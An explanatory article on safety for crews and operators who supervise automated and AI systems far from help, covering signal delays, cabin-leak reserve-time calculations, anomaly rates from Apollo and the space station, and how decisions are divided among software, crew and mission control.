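# Workplace safety for crews who supervise AI systems in remote places and in space

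## Who supervises AI systems in remote places, and what can harm them

Workplace safety for people who supervise AI and other automated systems in remote places means protecting them from injury, exhaustion and other harm when outside help is slow to arrive. Their workplaces include spacecraft, ships, offshore platforms, polar stations and the control rooms from which people run machines at distant sites. The subject draws on industrial safety, human factors research (the study of how people work with equipment) and above all human spaceflight, because NASA has kept unusually full records of what went wrong on its missions and who fixed it.

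On a spacecraft carrying four people to Mars, one crew member might supervise the software that removes carbon dioxide from the air and adds oxygen while the other three sleep. The engineers who know the equipment best are on Earth, and a signal can take up to 22 minutes to travel one way on a Mars mission (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026, *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*). If the carbon dioxide reading in one module begins to climb, then until the engineers can reply, the person on watch must decide alone whether the carbon dioxide scrubber has failed, the sensor has failed, or the three sleepers are breathing in a poorly ventilated area.

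That person's job is supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, watching it, and stepping in when needed, instead of operating it continuously. The climbing reading is an anomaly, meaning any behaviour people didn't expect, whether or not it proves dangerous. To deal with it, the watchkeeper needs situation awareness, which means understanding what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. This includes knowing whether the software has already speeded up the fans and whether it will shut something down. Workload is the mental and physical demand of a task on the person doing it, and researchers often measure it by questionnaire. A single odd reading adds little workload on a quiet night, but may be too much in the middle of a repair.

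The software may also act before anyone wakes up. Safing is an automatic action, approved in advance, that puts equipment into a safer state. *AI Space Cortex* (Burdick, 2025) describes the traditional version on robotic spacecraft, a "safe mode" that turns off non-essential parts to preserve the craft and keep its link with Earth. On a vehicle with people in it, the software has fewer options because it cannot turn off life support to save power.

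On 14 January 2015, a warning on the International Space Station indicated that ammonia, a toxic coolant, might be leaking into the cabin. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew shut themselves into the Russian segment. Controllers on the ground noticed that the signs they would expect from a real leak were missing. They traced the warning to a faulty data-handling unit and restarted it, and air measurements found no ammonia. Stopping the ventilation and retreating were both right given what anyone knew at the time. But people on the ground made the diagnosis, by talking to each other and looking at live data. Lopez-Francos and colleagues chose this event as a test case because a crew bound for Mars would have to make the diagnosis without help from the ground.

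### Sharing the hazard, or watching it from elsewhere

Supervisors aboard a spacecraft, an offshore platform or a polar station can be harmed when the system they oversee fails. A fault in the life-support software, for example, affects the air they breathe. Supervisors who oversee driverless trucks at a mine or an uncrewed ship from a control room are not in danger from the machine, but people near it are, such as a mechanic beside the truck or a fishing crew in the ship's path. A fault in a Mars rover endangers nobody. The screens and software can look much the same in all these jobs, so people easily confuse the jobs and apply the wrong protections.

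The crew are the people at the remote site who are exposed to its hazards. The main danger to them is bodily injury from fire, bad air, loss of pressure or moving machines. Exhaustion is a close second, because the same few people must keep watch, make repairs and then keep watch again. Isolation and confinement can also cause psychological strain. NASA counts them together as one of its five hazards of human spaceflight, along with distance from Earth, radiation, altered gravity and a hostile, closed environment.

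In a control room, the physical dangers are mostly limited to the effects of shift work and long, monotonous watching. Operators may also face the strain of seeing a colleague hurt on a camera feed and being unable to help. Blame is a greater burden for operators than for crews because their commands are recorded, they are present to answer for them, and people can be tempted to fault the last person who touched the controls for a failure that began in the design. Crew members can be blamed too, but in a serious accident they are usually also victims.

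So rest breaks and a second operator in the control room, though worthwhile, do not by themselves protect the mechanic at the mine, who needs a barrier or a stop button within reach. Where supervisors work also does not determine whether the machine they supervise can injure them. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment named SUPVIS Justin, in which astronauts aboard the space station gave tasks to a robot on the ground, and the robot planned and carried out the movements itself. The space station is a dangerous workplace, but a fault in that robot could not have injured the astronauts because it was on the ground.

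### How the space station gets its support today

The space station's crew shares its hazards but supervises little of it. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues report in *NASA’S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that more than 80 experts sit at consoles on the ground each day and monitor the station's telemetry, the stream of measurements it sends down. Together they have over 600 years of experience with its specific systems. Slightly fewer of them work overnight, but the main flight control room is always staffed. The crew typically cannot see this telemetry, and nobody expects them to watch it.

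The headcount depends on who is included. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, reports about 70 flight controllers, who cover 22 console disciplines across three daily shifts, and another 30 or more engineers who investigate hardware faults in the Mission Evaluation Room.

Controllers carry out some procedures entirely from the ground. When the crew carries one out, controllers follow along in real time, often reading the steps aloud, and the crew commonly pauses until they answer. Controllers sometimes reconfigure the station to test an idea about a fault without the crew knowing. Vera describes the written response procedures as "one failure deep", meaning that each covers a single thing going wrong. When two things go wrong together, controllers rely on their own judgement.

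Cargo ships and a way home also protect the crew. If the crew installs a spare part, ground teams can send up another at the next opportunity. If oxygen is leaking, the prospect of a delivery gives engineers more time to think. A docked spacecraft can bring the crew back to Earth within hours. Together, these protections make a hazardous place tolerably safe, but they come with what Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022), in the slides for the same paper, call "near-complete real-time dependence on experts on the ground".

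### What distance takes away

Crews at the Moon lose only part of their support from Earth. Telemetry may arrive some seconds late, and Buckland and colleagues expect most monitoring to stay on Earth, though controllers will have to follow several vehicles from several contractors at once. Even a short delay may lead controllers to avoid "commanding in the blind", which means sending an instruction to a vehicle without knowing its current state, and so to rely more on the crew to test ideas about a fault.

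On a Mars mission, the crew, with help from onboard software, would have to do essentially all the monitoring needed to catch a critical event in time. Such a mission would last about three years, with no resupply in transit, according to Vera. Evacuation would also be of little use, because three or four weeks after departure the trip back already takes a year. With few spares aboard, the crew would have to repair the broken component inside a unit, whereas a space station crew would replace the whole unit.

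Expertise is harder to replace than parts. The 2022 slides compare the 660 years of console experience on the ground with 91 years of relevant work experience for a crew of four, a figure estimated from the records of active astronauts. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, and their ratio probably understates the problem. D. Dempsey, a NASA training expert quoted in the slides, argues that four people with 25 years each cannot replace ten people with ten years each at ten different consoles, although the totals are equal. The number of distinct systems that somebody knows in depth matters more than the total years of experience. Astronauts also have to cover everything from power systems to medicine, and their knowledge fades between training and use.

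Remote crews on Earth have long faced some of these conditions. The slides compare the station with submarines, deep-sea oil rigs, Everest and an Antarctic winter by message delay, evacuation time and the capability available on site. A submarine can be badly cut off, but it carries around 150 people. An Antarctic station in winter may wait a long time for an aircraft, but its staff can usually talk to a specialist. A Mars crew would have only four people and could neither get a quick answer from Earth nor evacuate quickly. No workplace on Earth today combines all of these conditions, so evidence from rigs and polar stations is most useful where the conditions match.

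### The risk that NASA tracks

*Causal diagramming for assessing human system risk in spaceflight* explains that NASA tracks about 30 risks to the health and performance of its crews and judges each against eight reference missions, from short trips in low Earth orbit to Mars expeditions of up to three years. Most of these risks concern what spaceflight does to the body and mind, but Buckland and colleagues describe one as the danger that a crew cannot keep its own spacecraft working.

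Its older official name was the risk of adverse outcomes due to inadequate human-systems integration architecture, or HSIA. "Architecture" here means the whole arrangement by which people and machines communicate and work together, including the crew, ground experts, vehicle systems, data and displays. Gore, Vera and colleagues (2021) warn in *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture* that as real-time help from the ground decreases, crews may be unable to respond adequately to critical malfunctions that nobody anticipated, or to notice errors in safety-critical procedures.

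NASA scores each risk for likelihood and for consequence, with five as the top mark. The 2022 slides give these scores:

| Mission | Likelihood | Consequence | NASA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, up to a year | 5 | 2 | Accept |
| Lunar orbit, up to a year | 5 | 2 | Mitigate, or refine the standard |
| Lunar orbit and surface, under 30 days | 5 | 3 | Mitigate |
| Mars preparation, under a year | 5 | 4 | Mitigate |
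| Mars, 730 to 1,224 days | 5 | 5 | Mitigate |

The likelihood score is the same for every type of mission, because serious faults are already common enough close to Earth to get the top score. Ten of the eleven crewed Apollo missions had one that needed real-time help from the ground. Only the consequence score rises, because a fault that would lose a station crew some research time could kill a Mars crew. The high, or "red", rating for the lunar surface and Mars therefore does not depend on a forecast that those spacecraft will break down more often.

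According to the paper's text, ground support can contain the damage well on lunar missions of under 30 days, but the slides list short surface stays as needing mitigation. The Mars scores are extrapolated using a reasonable method that nobody has yet been able to check. NASA's researchers counted past anomalies, interviewed flight controllers and astronauts, reconstructed how teams had resolved faults on the station, and worked out how the same timelines would run on the way to Mars.

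By September 2025, NASA had renamed the risk on its page to *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations* (EIHSO). Links on the page still led to files under the HSIA name, so anyone searching the literature needs both names. The substance is nearly the same. Without the current level of ground support, a crew may fail to cope with a critical malfunction or carry out a safety-critical procedure. The new title emphasizes the crew's independence from Earth rather than inadequate system design.

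The 2022 slides also list four remedies that people tend to propose one at a time: more reliable hardware, AI that deals with the anomalies, continued support from mission control despite the delay, and more training. Buckland and colleagues argue that none is enough alone and that crews will need advances in all four. They write in their paper that AI "will not replace human creativity, critical thinking, and problem-solving". That claim dates from 2022, and AI has advanced so much since then that it is now weak support for caution about relying on AI. A stronger reason is that, besides a good diagnosis, the crew needs a sensor in the right place, a part that fits and somebody with the time to install it.

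### AI in use and on trial in 2026

In these workplaces, the term AI covers software ranging from hand-written rules to large language models. The established approach on spacecraft is fault detection, isolation and recovery, which uses programmed checks to detect known faults and apply prepared responses.

More ambitious autonomous systems are also in daily use, mostly on vehicles with nobody aboard. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) cites the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance, which use machine vision to judge hazards and steer around them, and the automated collision avoidance of the Starlink satellites. On Earth, mining companies run commercial fleets of driverless haul trucks. The rovers' record is encouraging, but it is a poor guide to autonomy in a crewed cabin. A rover that meets a doubtful rock can stop and wait for instructions from Earth, but a crew's life support has to keep running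 during the wait.

AI systems that would help a crew look after its own spacecraft are still being tested. In January 2026 NASA asked companies what they could offer in AI that detects anomalies, explains them and drafts a response, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* (2026). The request was for planning only and did not offer a contract. At the time, NASA was evaluating candidate technologies on simulated data, testbeds and station data, including data from power distribution, urine processing and carbon dioxide removal.

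In October 2026, Lopez-Francos and colleagues published a prototype AI assistant (software that detects or diagnoses problems and advises the crew, with or without power to act). A software agent questions the crew through a small talking robot, sends a second, mobile robot to inspect the suspect equipment, and explains how each finding changes the likely cause. The crew must approve any consequential action except safing approved beforehand. The team ran the full ammonia scenario in hardware, but with synthetic telemetry and a simulated ammonia reading. They present the run as proof that the parts work together and do not claim that the assistant helps crews diagnose faults better.

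Burdick's AI control system for a robotic lander has also run on a ground testbed. Wang, Deng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the wider field of robots built on foundation models (large, broadly trained models that developers reuse for many tasks). They find that comparisons on Earth show real benefits, but that the transfer to space conditions and limited onboard computing "remains insufficiently tested".

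### The Moon base

Crews and remotely commanded machines are most likely to meet next at the Moon's south pole. In March 2026 NASA announced a three-phase plan for a base there, paused its planned lunar-orbit station, Gateway, and set an initial target of a crewed landing every six months after the first few missions. NASA's *Moon Base User’s Guide* (2026) puts the first crewed base mission in phase one, twice-yearly crewed missions in phase two and a continuous crew in phase three.

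In October NASA said its moon plans were still on schedule, according to ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026). Artemis III is due to practise docking with two lunar landers in Earth orbit in summer 2027, and Artemis IV is to land astronauts in 2028. The first robotic launch for the base was due by the end of 2026. Dinner (2026) reports in *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts, new missions* that in November the agency announced up to $10 billion in cargo contracts towards a base for astronauts by 2032. Permanent occupation would follow by 2036.

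These dates may slip. Scientific American's *Inside NASA's 'very ambitious' moon base plan* reported that policy experts doubted the 2028 date, mainly because the landers were not ready. It also noted that only half of the uncrewed landings attempted this century had succeeded. If the dates do slip, crews will face much the same hazards later.

For years, the base would stand empty between visits while controllers on Earth ran its machines, and each new crew would live and work among those machines. NASA's guide lists phase-one functions that no existing equipment fully provides yet, including controlling surface robots from Earth, commanding equipment while no crew is present, and providing safeguards for automated machines that operate near people. Under the guide's plan, crews would stay for days to weeks at first and later for a month or more. The longer stays would pass the 30-day mark,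 after which Buckland and colleagues think the station's way of working is no longer safe.

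## Working out how much time the crew has

Distant experts can help with a fault only if their help arrives before the harm does, so anyone planning for a crew's safety has to compare two times. One is the time to effect, which runs from the start of a fault to the harm it causes if nobody acts. The other is the time that outside help takes:

time for help = detection + signal out + deliberation + signal back + execution

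Detection lasts until a person or software notices the fault. A report then travels to the control centre, controllers work out what to do, their answer travels back, and the crew or the equipment carries it out. If all this takes longer than the time to effect, the crew or the automation must act without the control centre. If the crew can't notice the fault, decide and act within that time either, only safing can prevent the harm.

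The sum covers a single exchange. If controllers have to ask whether a valve is open before advising, that adds another round trip and more time for deliberation. If help has to come in person, as when an offshore platform needs a specialist, travel time replaces the time for the return signal.

Deliberation is usually the hardest part to estimate. *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations* (Wu, Parisi and colleagues) describes the launch of Apollo 12, when lightning struck the rocket twice in the first minute and the alarms indicated a complete electrical failure. A flight controller recognised the pattern in the garbled telemetry within a few minutes because he happened to have seen it in an earlier test. Without him, the diagnosis might have taken far longer.

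A fault on the space station in December 2013 took days to resolve. *Extreme Problem Solving II*, by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, describes how a pump shut down when one of the station's two cooling loops became too cold, which put about half the equipment at risk of overheating. Controllers started recovery procedures within minutes, but half an hour passed before they realised the loop was still too cold. Astronauts eventually had to replace the pump module on a spacewalk.

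The paper then describes a hypothetical case of the same fault on the way to Mars. The crew would face more than 30 alarms in the first half hour and might have to start recovering the pump within the first hour. Suppose experts on Earth again needed half an hour of data to see that the loop was too cold. At the longest Mars delay, the last of that data would reach them 52 minutes after the shutdown, and their warning would reach the crew after 74 minutes at the earliest.

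This fault also had more than one time to effect. Equipment would overheat if the pump stayed off, but if it ran, cold fluid could freeze a heat exchanger and cause an ammonia leak. A crew in that position has to work to the shorter time. Throughout the episode, a second failure, in the other loop, would have left the station with no cooling. Vera lists the "next worst outcome" beside time to effect among the things flight controllers weigh, and a planner should weigh it too, because another failure may cut the time available from hours to minutes.

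### How long a signal takes, and when none gets through

Signal delay is rarely the problem for a site on Earth. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a message relayed through it takes about a quarter of a second one way. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, puts the one-way delay in low Earth orbit at under two seconds. In both places, detection, deliberation and execution take up nearly all the time.

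For the Moon, the same review gives a round-trip signal delay of about 3 seconds for Apollo and an expected 4 to 14 seconds for Artemis, NASA's current lunar programme. The Moon is no further away now, so the increase has to come from the equipment. Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, was due to reach 252,760 miles from Earth, according to NASA. Light covers that distance in 1.36 seconds, or 2.7 seconds for the round trip. Relay and processing add the rest. A signal may pass through a relay satellite, an antenna on Earth and the network that links the antenna to the control centre. At each stage, equipment has to receive a block of data, check it for errors and often queue it before sending it on. Compressing and encrypting voice and video adds more time.

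Published forecasts of the communication delay for Artemis differ. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* (Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues, 2025) gives 4 to 12 seconds one way, which would be 8 to 24 seconds round trip. The published ranges are so similar that the groups may be using "delay" in different senses. NASA does not seem to have published a measured delay from Artemis II that would settle this. Until it does, planning with the longer figure is safer. A ten-second difference doesn't matter for a slow leak, but it matters a good deal when controllers are talking an astronaut through a step that could go wrong.

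A signal takes up to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a reply can take up to 44 minutes, plus the time controllers spend thinking. When the planets are closest, the signal takes only about 3 minutes each way. The crew may therefore have to handle a fault alone that controllers could have handled some months earlier in the voyage, so a planner needs to compare the reply time with the time the crew has to act at each stage of the mission.

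Sometimes no signal gets through at all. The Moon blocked Artemis II's radio link for about 40 minutes while the spacecraft was behind it, according to CTV News' *What to know about the 40 minute communications blackout*, and Good Morning America reported a planned six-minute blackout during re-entry. Mars crews would lose contact for nearly two weeks when the Sun comes between the planets. If a fault begins just as contact is lost, the whole blackout is added to the time the crew must wait for help. A crew behind the Moon can be on their own for almost as long as a Mars crew waiting for a reply. Controllers know when these blackouts will happen and can schedule risky work around a 40-minute one, but little maintenance can wait two weeks.

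| Link | One-way delay | Round-trip delay | Predictable blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site on Earth, geostationary satellite | about 0.25 s | about 0.5 s | – |
| Low Earth orbit | under 2 s | under 4 s | – |
| Moon, Apollo | about 1.5 s | about 3 s | behind the Moon |
| Moon, Artemis, lower forecast | 2–7 s | 4–14 s | about 40 min behind the Moon (Artemis II) |
| Moon, Artemis, higher forecast | 4–12 s | 8–24 s | as above |
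| Mars at its furthest | about 22 min | about 44 min | nearly two weeks |

### A leaking cabin

In most faults the time to effect is an estimate. In a cabin leak the crew can calculate it with a pressure gauge and a watch. Tobias and McMillan (2023), in *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions*, give the formula that space station crews use for reserve time, the time left before pressure falls to the minimum allowed:

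reserve time = P × (1 / (dP/dt)) × ln(Pmin / P)

P is the present pressure and dP/dt is its rate of change, which is negative in a leak. Pmin is 490 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), against about 760 at sea level. Below 490, some essential equipment stops working. The risk of hypoxia, or oxygen shortage in the body, starts to rise at a slightly higher pressure, so the crew may think less clearly before the reserve time is up.

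The formula follows from the way air escapes into a vacuum. The denser the air in the cabin, the faster it flows out through a given hole, so at a steady temperature the pressure falls at a rate proportional to itself:

dP/dt = −kP

The constant k depends on the size of the hole and the volume of the cabin. The solution is an exponential decline from the starting pressure P₀:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−kt)

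Setting P(t) equal to Pmin and solving for t gives:

t = (1/k) × ln(P₀ / Pmin)

The crew can't measure k directly, but it equals −(dP/dt)/P₀, and they can read dP/dt and P₀ off the gauge. Substituting this expression for k gives the station's formula. The time comes out positive because dP/dt is negative when pressure is falling, and the logarithm of a number below one is also negative.

At 760 mmHg, a loss of 5 mmHg a minute leaves about 67 minutes, and a loss of 10 leaves about 33. Simple division gives 54 and 27 minutes, which are too short because the leak slows as the pressure drops. The crew cannot use all of that time because station procedures require them to stop looking for the leak and retreat behind a closed hatch once ten minutes remain. The table applies that rule to a crew at the longest Mars delay.

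| Pressure loss at 760 mmHg | Reserve time | Time before the ten-minute limit | Left after a 44-minute round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mmHg a minute | 167 min | 157 min | 113 min |
| 5 mmHg a minute | 67 min | 57 min | 13 min |
| 6.2 mmHg a minute | 54 min | 44 min | none |
| 10 mmHg a minute | 33 min | 23 min | none; the reply comes 21 min late |

Controllers on Earth could hardly help even with the 5 mmHg leak. They would have to study the data and write an answer, and the crew would have to carry it out, all within 13 minutes.

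These figures hold only while the cabin stays the same size and nobody adds gas, so when the alarm sounds, the station's software shuts off whatever gas supplies it can to let the crew measure the true leak rate. Shutting a hatch to narrow down the search leaves less air on the leaking side. Halving the volume there halves the reserve time, so the crew must recalculate after closing each hatch. The onboard computers do the same calculation, but crews learn to do it by hand because a leak may cut them off from a working computer.

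Volume matters even more when comparing spacecraft. Orion, the capsule that flew Artemis II, has about 2% of the station's volume, and its crew have no second compartment to retreat to. A hole that would give the station's crew 67 minutes would give the crew of a cabin that small about 80 seconds, assuming the same pressures and no added gas. Even a controller with no signal delay could do very little in that time.

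Artemis II had a false leak warning. Astronaut Victor Glover recalled that it came 15 minutes before the engine burn that would send the crew to the Moon, and that five minutes later it could have changed everything (Dobrijevic, 2026, *'Cabin leak suspected'*). Michigan Public's *NASA's Artemis II has left Earth's orbit* (2026) reports that controllers saw steady pressure and temperature and quickly ruled out a leak, while the crew wondered whether they would have to find a way home within a day. The burn went ahead. The crew's time was limited by the deadline for a decision, which would have applied however slowly a real leak had progressed. Orion was still close to Earth, but if the one-way delay had been more than seven and a half minutes, no answer could have reached the crew before the burn, even if controllers had replied instantly.

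A slow leak gives the crew much more time to decide what to do. The station's Russian segment has leaked on and off for about six years. Spaceflight Now's *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule* (2026) reports that after new leaks appeared in June, NASA sent five people to a docked capsule while Russian colleagues prepared a more extensive repair. NASA called them back when the Russians decided only to take measurements that day. NASA did not state the leak rate, so outsiders can't work out the reserve time. The precaution still makes sense because work on a cracked wall might turn a slow leak into a fast one.

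### How often urgent faults occur

Valinia, Folta and colleagues (2023) made the main attempt to estimate this for Mars in *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars*, a study for NASA's Engineering and Safety Center. They looked for the mission designs with the least combined risk from radiation, weightlessness and distance from Earth. They counted 67 high-priority anomalies on the station from 2001 to 2019, of which 33, or about 1.7 a year, were vehicle faults that needed urgent diagnosis.

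If such faults occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−1.7T). On a three-year Mars mission, the expected number of faults is 5.1, and the chance of at least one is about 99.4%.

The count of 33 urgent faults is reasonably firm. Wu and colleagues at one point describe all 67 anomalies as needing urgent diagnosis, which would double the rate, but their own tally of significant incidents on the station is also 33. The assumption of a constant rate is more doubtful. Valinia and colleagues report three to four urgent faults a year during the station's first six years, which would account for 18 to 24 of the 33 and leave roughly 0.7 to 1.2 a year afterwards. A three-year mission has an 87% to 97% chance of at least one urgent fault at the later rate, and a chance above 99.9% at the early rate,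 with nine to twelve faults expected.

A Mars ship would be new, so the early rate is probably the better guide unless the ship first spends a long time near Earth. Ground tests have already understated one fault in Orion. Starlust's *Will the helium leak in Orion affect Artemis II's re-entry?* reports that helium leaked about ten times faster in flight than before launch and that the valves will need extensive redesign. The leak did not endanger the crew, because after the burn towards the Moon they could have finished the mission without that helium.

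Significant incidents were far more frequent on Apollo. Wu and colleagues count 362 anomalies on its eleven crewed missions, 35 of them significant. Those missions spent a little over 100 days in space in total, so a significant incident happened about every three days, compared with every seven months on the station. The Apollo craft were new, and their short flights were full of launches, engine burns, dockings and landings. This suggests that a crew's activities matter at least as much as the length of its mission. A Mars mission would have months of quiet cruising and a few busy days, when its faults may well cluster. For the same average number of faults, clustering makes a mission with no faults somewhat more likely, but it also makes two faults arriving together more likely.

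The station is also larger than a Mars ship and has far more equipment to fail, so its rate should be higher than a Mars ship's. But it also gets fresh spares and repairs planned on Earth, which should lower its rate, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

A shorter trip would help, but only partly. Valinia and colleagues studied round trips of 400 days or less and estimate that these would cut failures by a factor of two to three. At 1.7 faults a year, a 400-day mission still has an 84% chance of at least one. The crew would be just as far from help, and the faster trip would need much more propellant and probably a more complicated ship.

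### From a fault to one that nobody resolves

The 99% is not the chance of disaster, or even the chance that the crew will have to act before Earth can answer. Wu and colleagues classed an anomaly as significant if it met any one of three criteria: it affected a critical system, it used up an essential resource, or it had no set procedure, an unclear cause and possibly a short time to effect. Some of the 33 station faults and 35 Apollo incidents could therefore have waited 44 minutes. Nobody seems to have published a count of those that could not, which is the number a planner most needs.

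The crew have to treat each alarm as urgent until they find out that it isn't. According to Vera's slides, the station has had 660 alarms of the class that calls for immediate action to prevent injury, death or damage, or about 29 a year. At that rate, a Mars crew would have to make the time comparison nearly 90 times in three years.

Valinia and colleagues distinguish significant anomalies from unresolved ones, which the crew and their onboard systems cannot fix. Their curve for significant anomalies is based on the station's record. Their curve for unresolved ones is notional and illustrates how several influences might combine. As the mission goes on, the crew get to know their ship better, but spares run down and training fades. Radiation and weightlessness may also wear the crew down and slow their response. Valinia and colleagues expect support from Earth to be weakest when the crew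 need it most, on arrival at Mars and during work on the surface.

If the crew fail to resolve a fraction q of their urgent faults, and 5.1 such faults are expected, the chance of at least one unresolved fault is 1 − e^(−5.1q). That chance is about 5% if they fail at one fault in a hundred, 40% if they fail at one in ten, and 92% if they fail at one in two. The station's record can't be used to estimate q, because the control room helped its crews with all 33 faults.

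## Dividing decisions among the AI, the crew and distant controllers

When something goes wrong on the space station, controllers on the ground make most of the decisions. Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, cite an analysis that split the station's decision-making into 14 functions. Mission control performed 11 of them alone, and the crew performed the other three while talking to controllers. A crew far from Earth will have to make many of these decisions itself or leave them to software, and planners need to settle before departure which decisions go to each.

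A single event can call for several kinds of decision. In June 2024, five thrusters failed as Boeing's Starliner capsule approached the station. Wu recounts in *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* that the crew could no longer abandon the docking after the third failure. After the fourth, the astronaut Butch Wilmore, who was flying by hand, could not fully control the craft. Controllers worked out how to recover all but one of the thrusters, and the software then flew the docking. If messages had taken 20 minutes to travel each way, the controllers' plan would probably have reached Wilmore too late.

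Planners therefore have to divide decisions task by task. For each task they can choose among four arrangements:

- The software acts at once and tells people afterwards, for example by stopping the ventilation when a sensor reports toxic gas.
- The software recommends an action, such as restarting a data unit, and a crew member approves or rejects it.
- The crew decide for themselves, using whatever information the software can give them.
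- Controllers decide, and send a command to the vehicle or an instruction to the crew.

Any decision left to controllers also needs a backup decision-maker in case the link fails. NASA's *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* describes software, designed for the paused Gateway station, that plans a response to an unexpected loss of contact with Earth.

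### Levels of automation

Engineers often grade these arrangements more finely. The best-known scale, by Thomas Sheridan, has ten levels, ranging from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, by Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, adapts the idea for a proposed NASA space plane. Its scale has eight levels, which designers apply separately to four stages of a task: observing, working out what the observations mean, deciding, and acting. Software might filter and rank all the incoming data without help (level 6 for observing) but act only after a person approves (level 3 for acting).

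No single number can therefore describe how autonomous a spacecraft is. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, takes the same view of aircraft. In its safety framework, designers automate specific tasks rather than the aircraft itself, and approval criteria differ by type of task.

At level 3 for acting on the NASA scale, the computer waits for approval. At levels 4 and 5, it acts unless somebody vetoes the action within a limited time. If nobody answers, the vehicle stays as it was at level 3 but changes at levels 4 and 5. This matters a lot to a crew who are asleep, outside in spacesuits or already short of oxygen. A veto is also useless to people who can't reply before the time runs out. If the window is ten minutes, a Mars crew can veto the action but controllers on Earth can't.

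Proud and colleagues wrote a questionnaire, with 35 questions about each function, to choose its level of automation. The answers set two limits, the most automation that users would trust and the most that would repay its cost, and the designer takes the lower. In a first trial, functions used during launch scored as more automated than those used in orbit because launch allows so little time. Deciding scored as the least automated stage, which the team attributed to NASA's long habit of leaving decisions to people. The team had not yet calibrated the scores, so the results could only rank functions against each other. The questions covered how to divide work between people and computers but not between crew and controllers, which is the harder division for a crew on the way to Mars.

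### Criteria for the choice

Time to effect comes first because it rules out some of the options. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018) collects specialists' estimates of how long each spacecraft system can go without a human response before a fault becomes critical. The study is about an empty ship in Mars orbit, but it also gives figures for current systems, mostly from the station. The last column of the table below compares those figures with a 44-minute round-trip delay.

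| System or fault | Time until critical today | Who could act in time near Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Power distribution | milliseconds | software only |
| Fire, toxic air, hull breach | seconds | software first, then the crew |
| Thrusters | seconds | software, or a pilot already at the controls |
| Water leak | minutes | software or crew |
| Cooling loops | minutes to hours | crew; controllers only for the slowest faults |
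| Water quality | weeks | controllers |

These are times for the worst faults of each kind. A small hull leak, for instance, can leave the crew an hour or more.

Today's division of work is a poor guide to who is better at each task. Badger explains that designers of crewed vehicles automated the response to critical faults during launch and re-entry because no crew could react fast enough. In orbit, they left people to handle many faults, partly because simpler software was cheaper and needed less computing hardware.

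Designers can also change how much time is available for a decision. If a power system can shed unneeded loads and connect a spare battery, the crew may have hours to respond to a fault that would otherwise have become critical in milliseconds. A planner who doesn't want to give software authority over a decision can therefore sometimes use better hardware to give the crew more time, though this adds mass.

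When there is time for more than one arrangement, the choice also depends on whether anyone can undo the action, how good the evidence is, and how much harm a wrong action would do. Restarting a fan is easy to undo, while venting a module's air into space is not. Closing a hatch may be reversible for the machinery but fatal to someone on the wrong side of it. Vera notes that flight controllers judge the evidence by asking whether several warnings have a common cause and whether the other signs of a real fault are present. Software that skips these checks can do harm. Badger warns that a failed electronics box could send a false signal, set off an emergency response and leave the whole spacecraft in an abnormal state.

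A simple calculation shows how the criteria fit together. Let p be the chance that the hazard is real, H the extra harm from waiting for a person if it is real, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting at once is better on average when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives:

p > C / (C + H)

If a person can answer well before the harm occurs, H is close to zero, the threshold is close to 100%, and the software should wait. An irreversible action has a large C, which also raises the threshold. Stopping the ventilation has a small C and, if ammonia is leaking, a very large H. If H is a thousand times C, the software should act on any warning with more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. Nobody knows the true ratio, but if that guess were ten times too high, the threshold would still be only about 1%. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and it's worth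 using any available time to get better evidence.

### NASA's thresholds

NASA researchers have also proposed how the division of decisions should change with distance. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (2023), Parisi, Panontin and colleagues searched Apollo and station records for times when controllers had to step in quickly, and examined how various delays would have affected those interventions. Wu's slides present the result as a series of levels with examples. All the delays are round-trip.

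| Round-trip delay | What passes to the crew | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1.5 s | almost nothing | the space station today |
| About 3 s | piloting | landing on the Moon in Apollo |
| 5–10 s | complex tasks without live oversight | an ultrasound scan that a doctor on Earth would normally guide |
| 1–5 min | some urgent decisions | restarting a critical system that stops unexpectedly |
| About 10 min | management of the whole vehicle | tracing a dangerous fault of unknown origin |

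Both sources call these times notional. Parisi and colleagues had no mission data for delays above three seconds. They also found that few simulated missions had used delays as short as those expected at the Moon, or faults as complex and urgent as real ones. The order of the steps is more believable than the times, because live oversight needs faster replies than planning does.

If the numbers are roughly right, crews on the Moon will lose live oversight but keep most other help with the delay of 5 to 14 seconds that Parisi and colleagues expect for Artemis. When Mars is closest, a signal's round trip takes about six minutes, which falls between the last two steps, so controllers might still manage part of the vehicle for a few weeks. Training the crew for the longest delay and keeping one arrangement throughout would probably be safer than handing work back to Earth and then taking it over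 again.

Assigning decisions by communication delay alone can only set a default, because how quickly a problem develops also matters. A short circuit happens too fast for controllers to handle even on the space station, but they can take charge of a slow change in water quality when the crew is at Mars.

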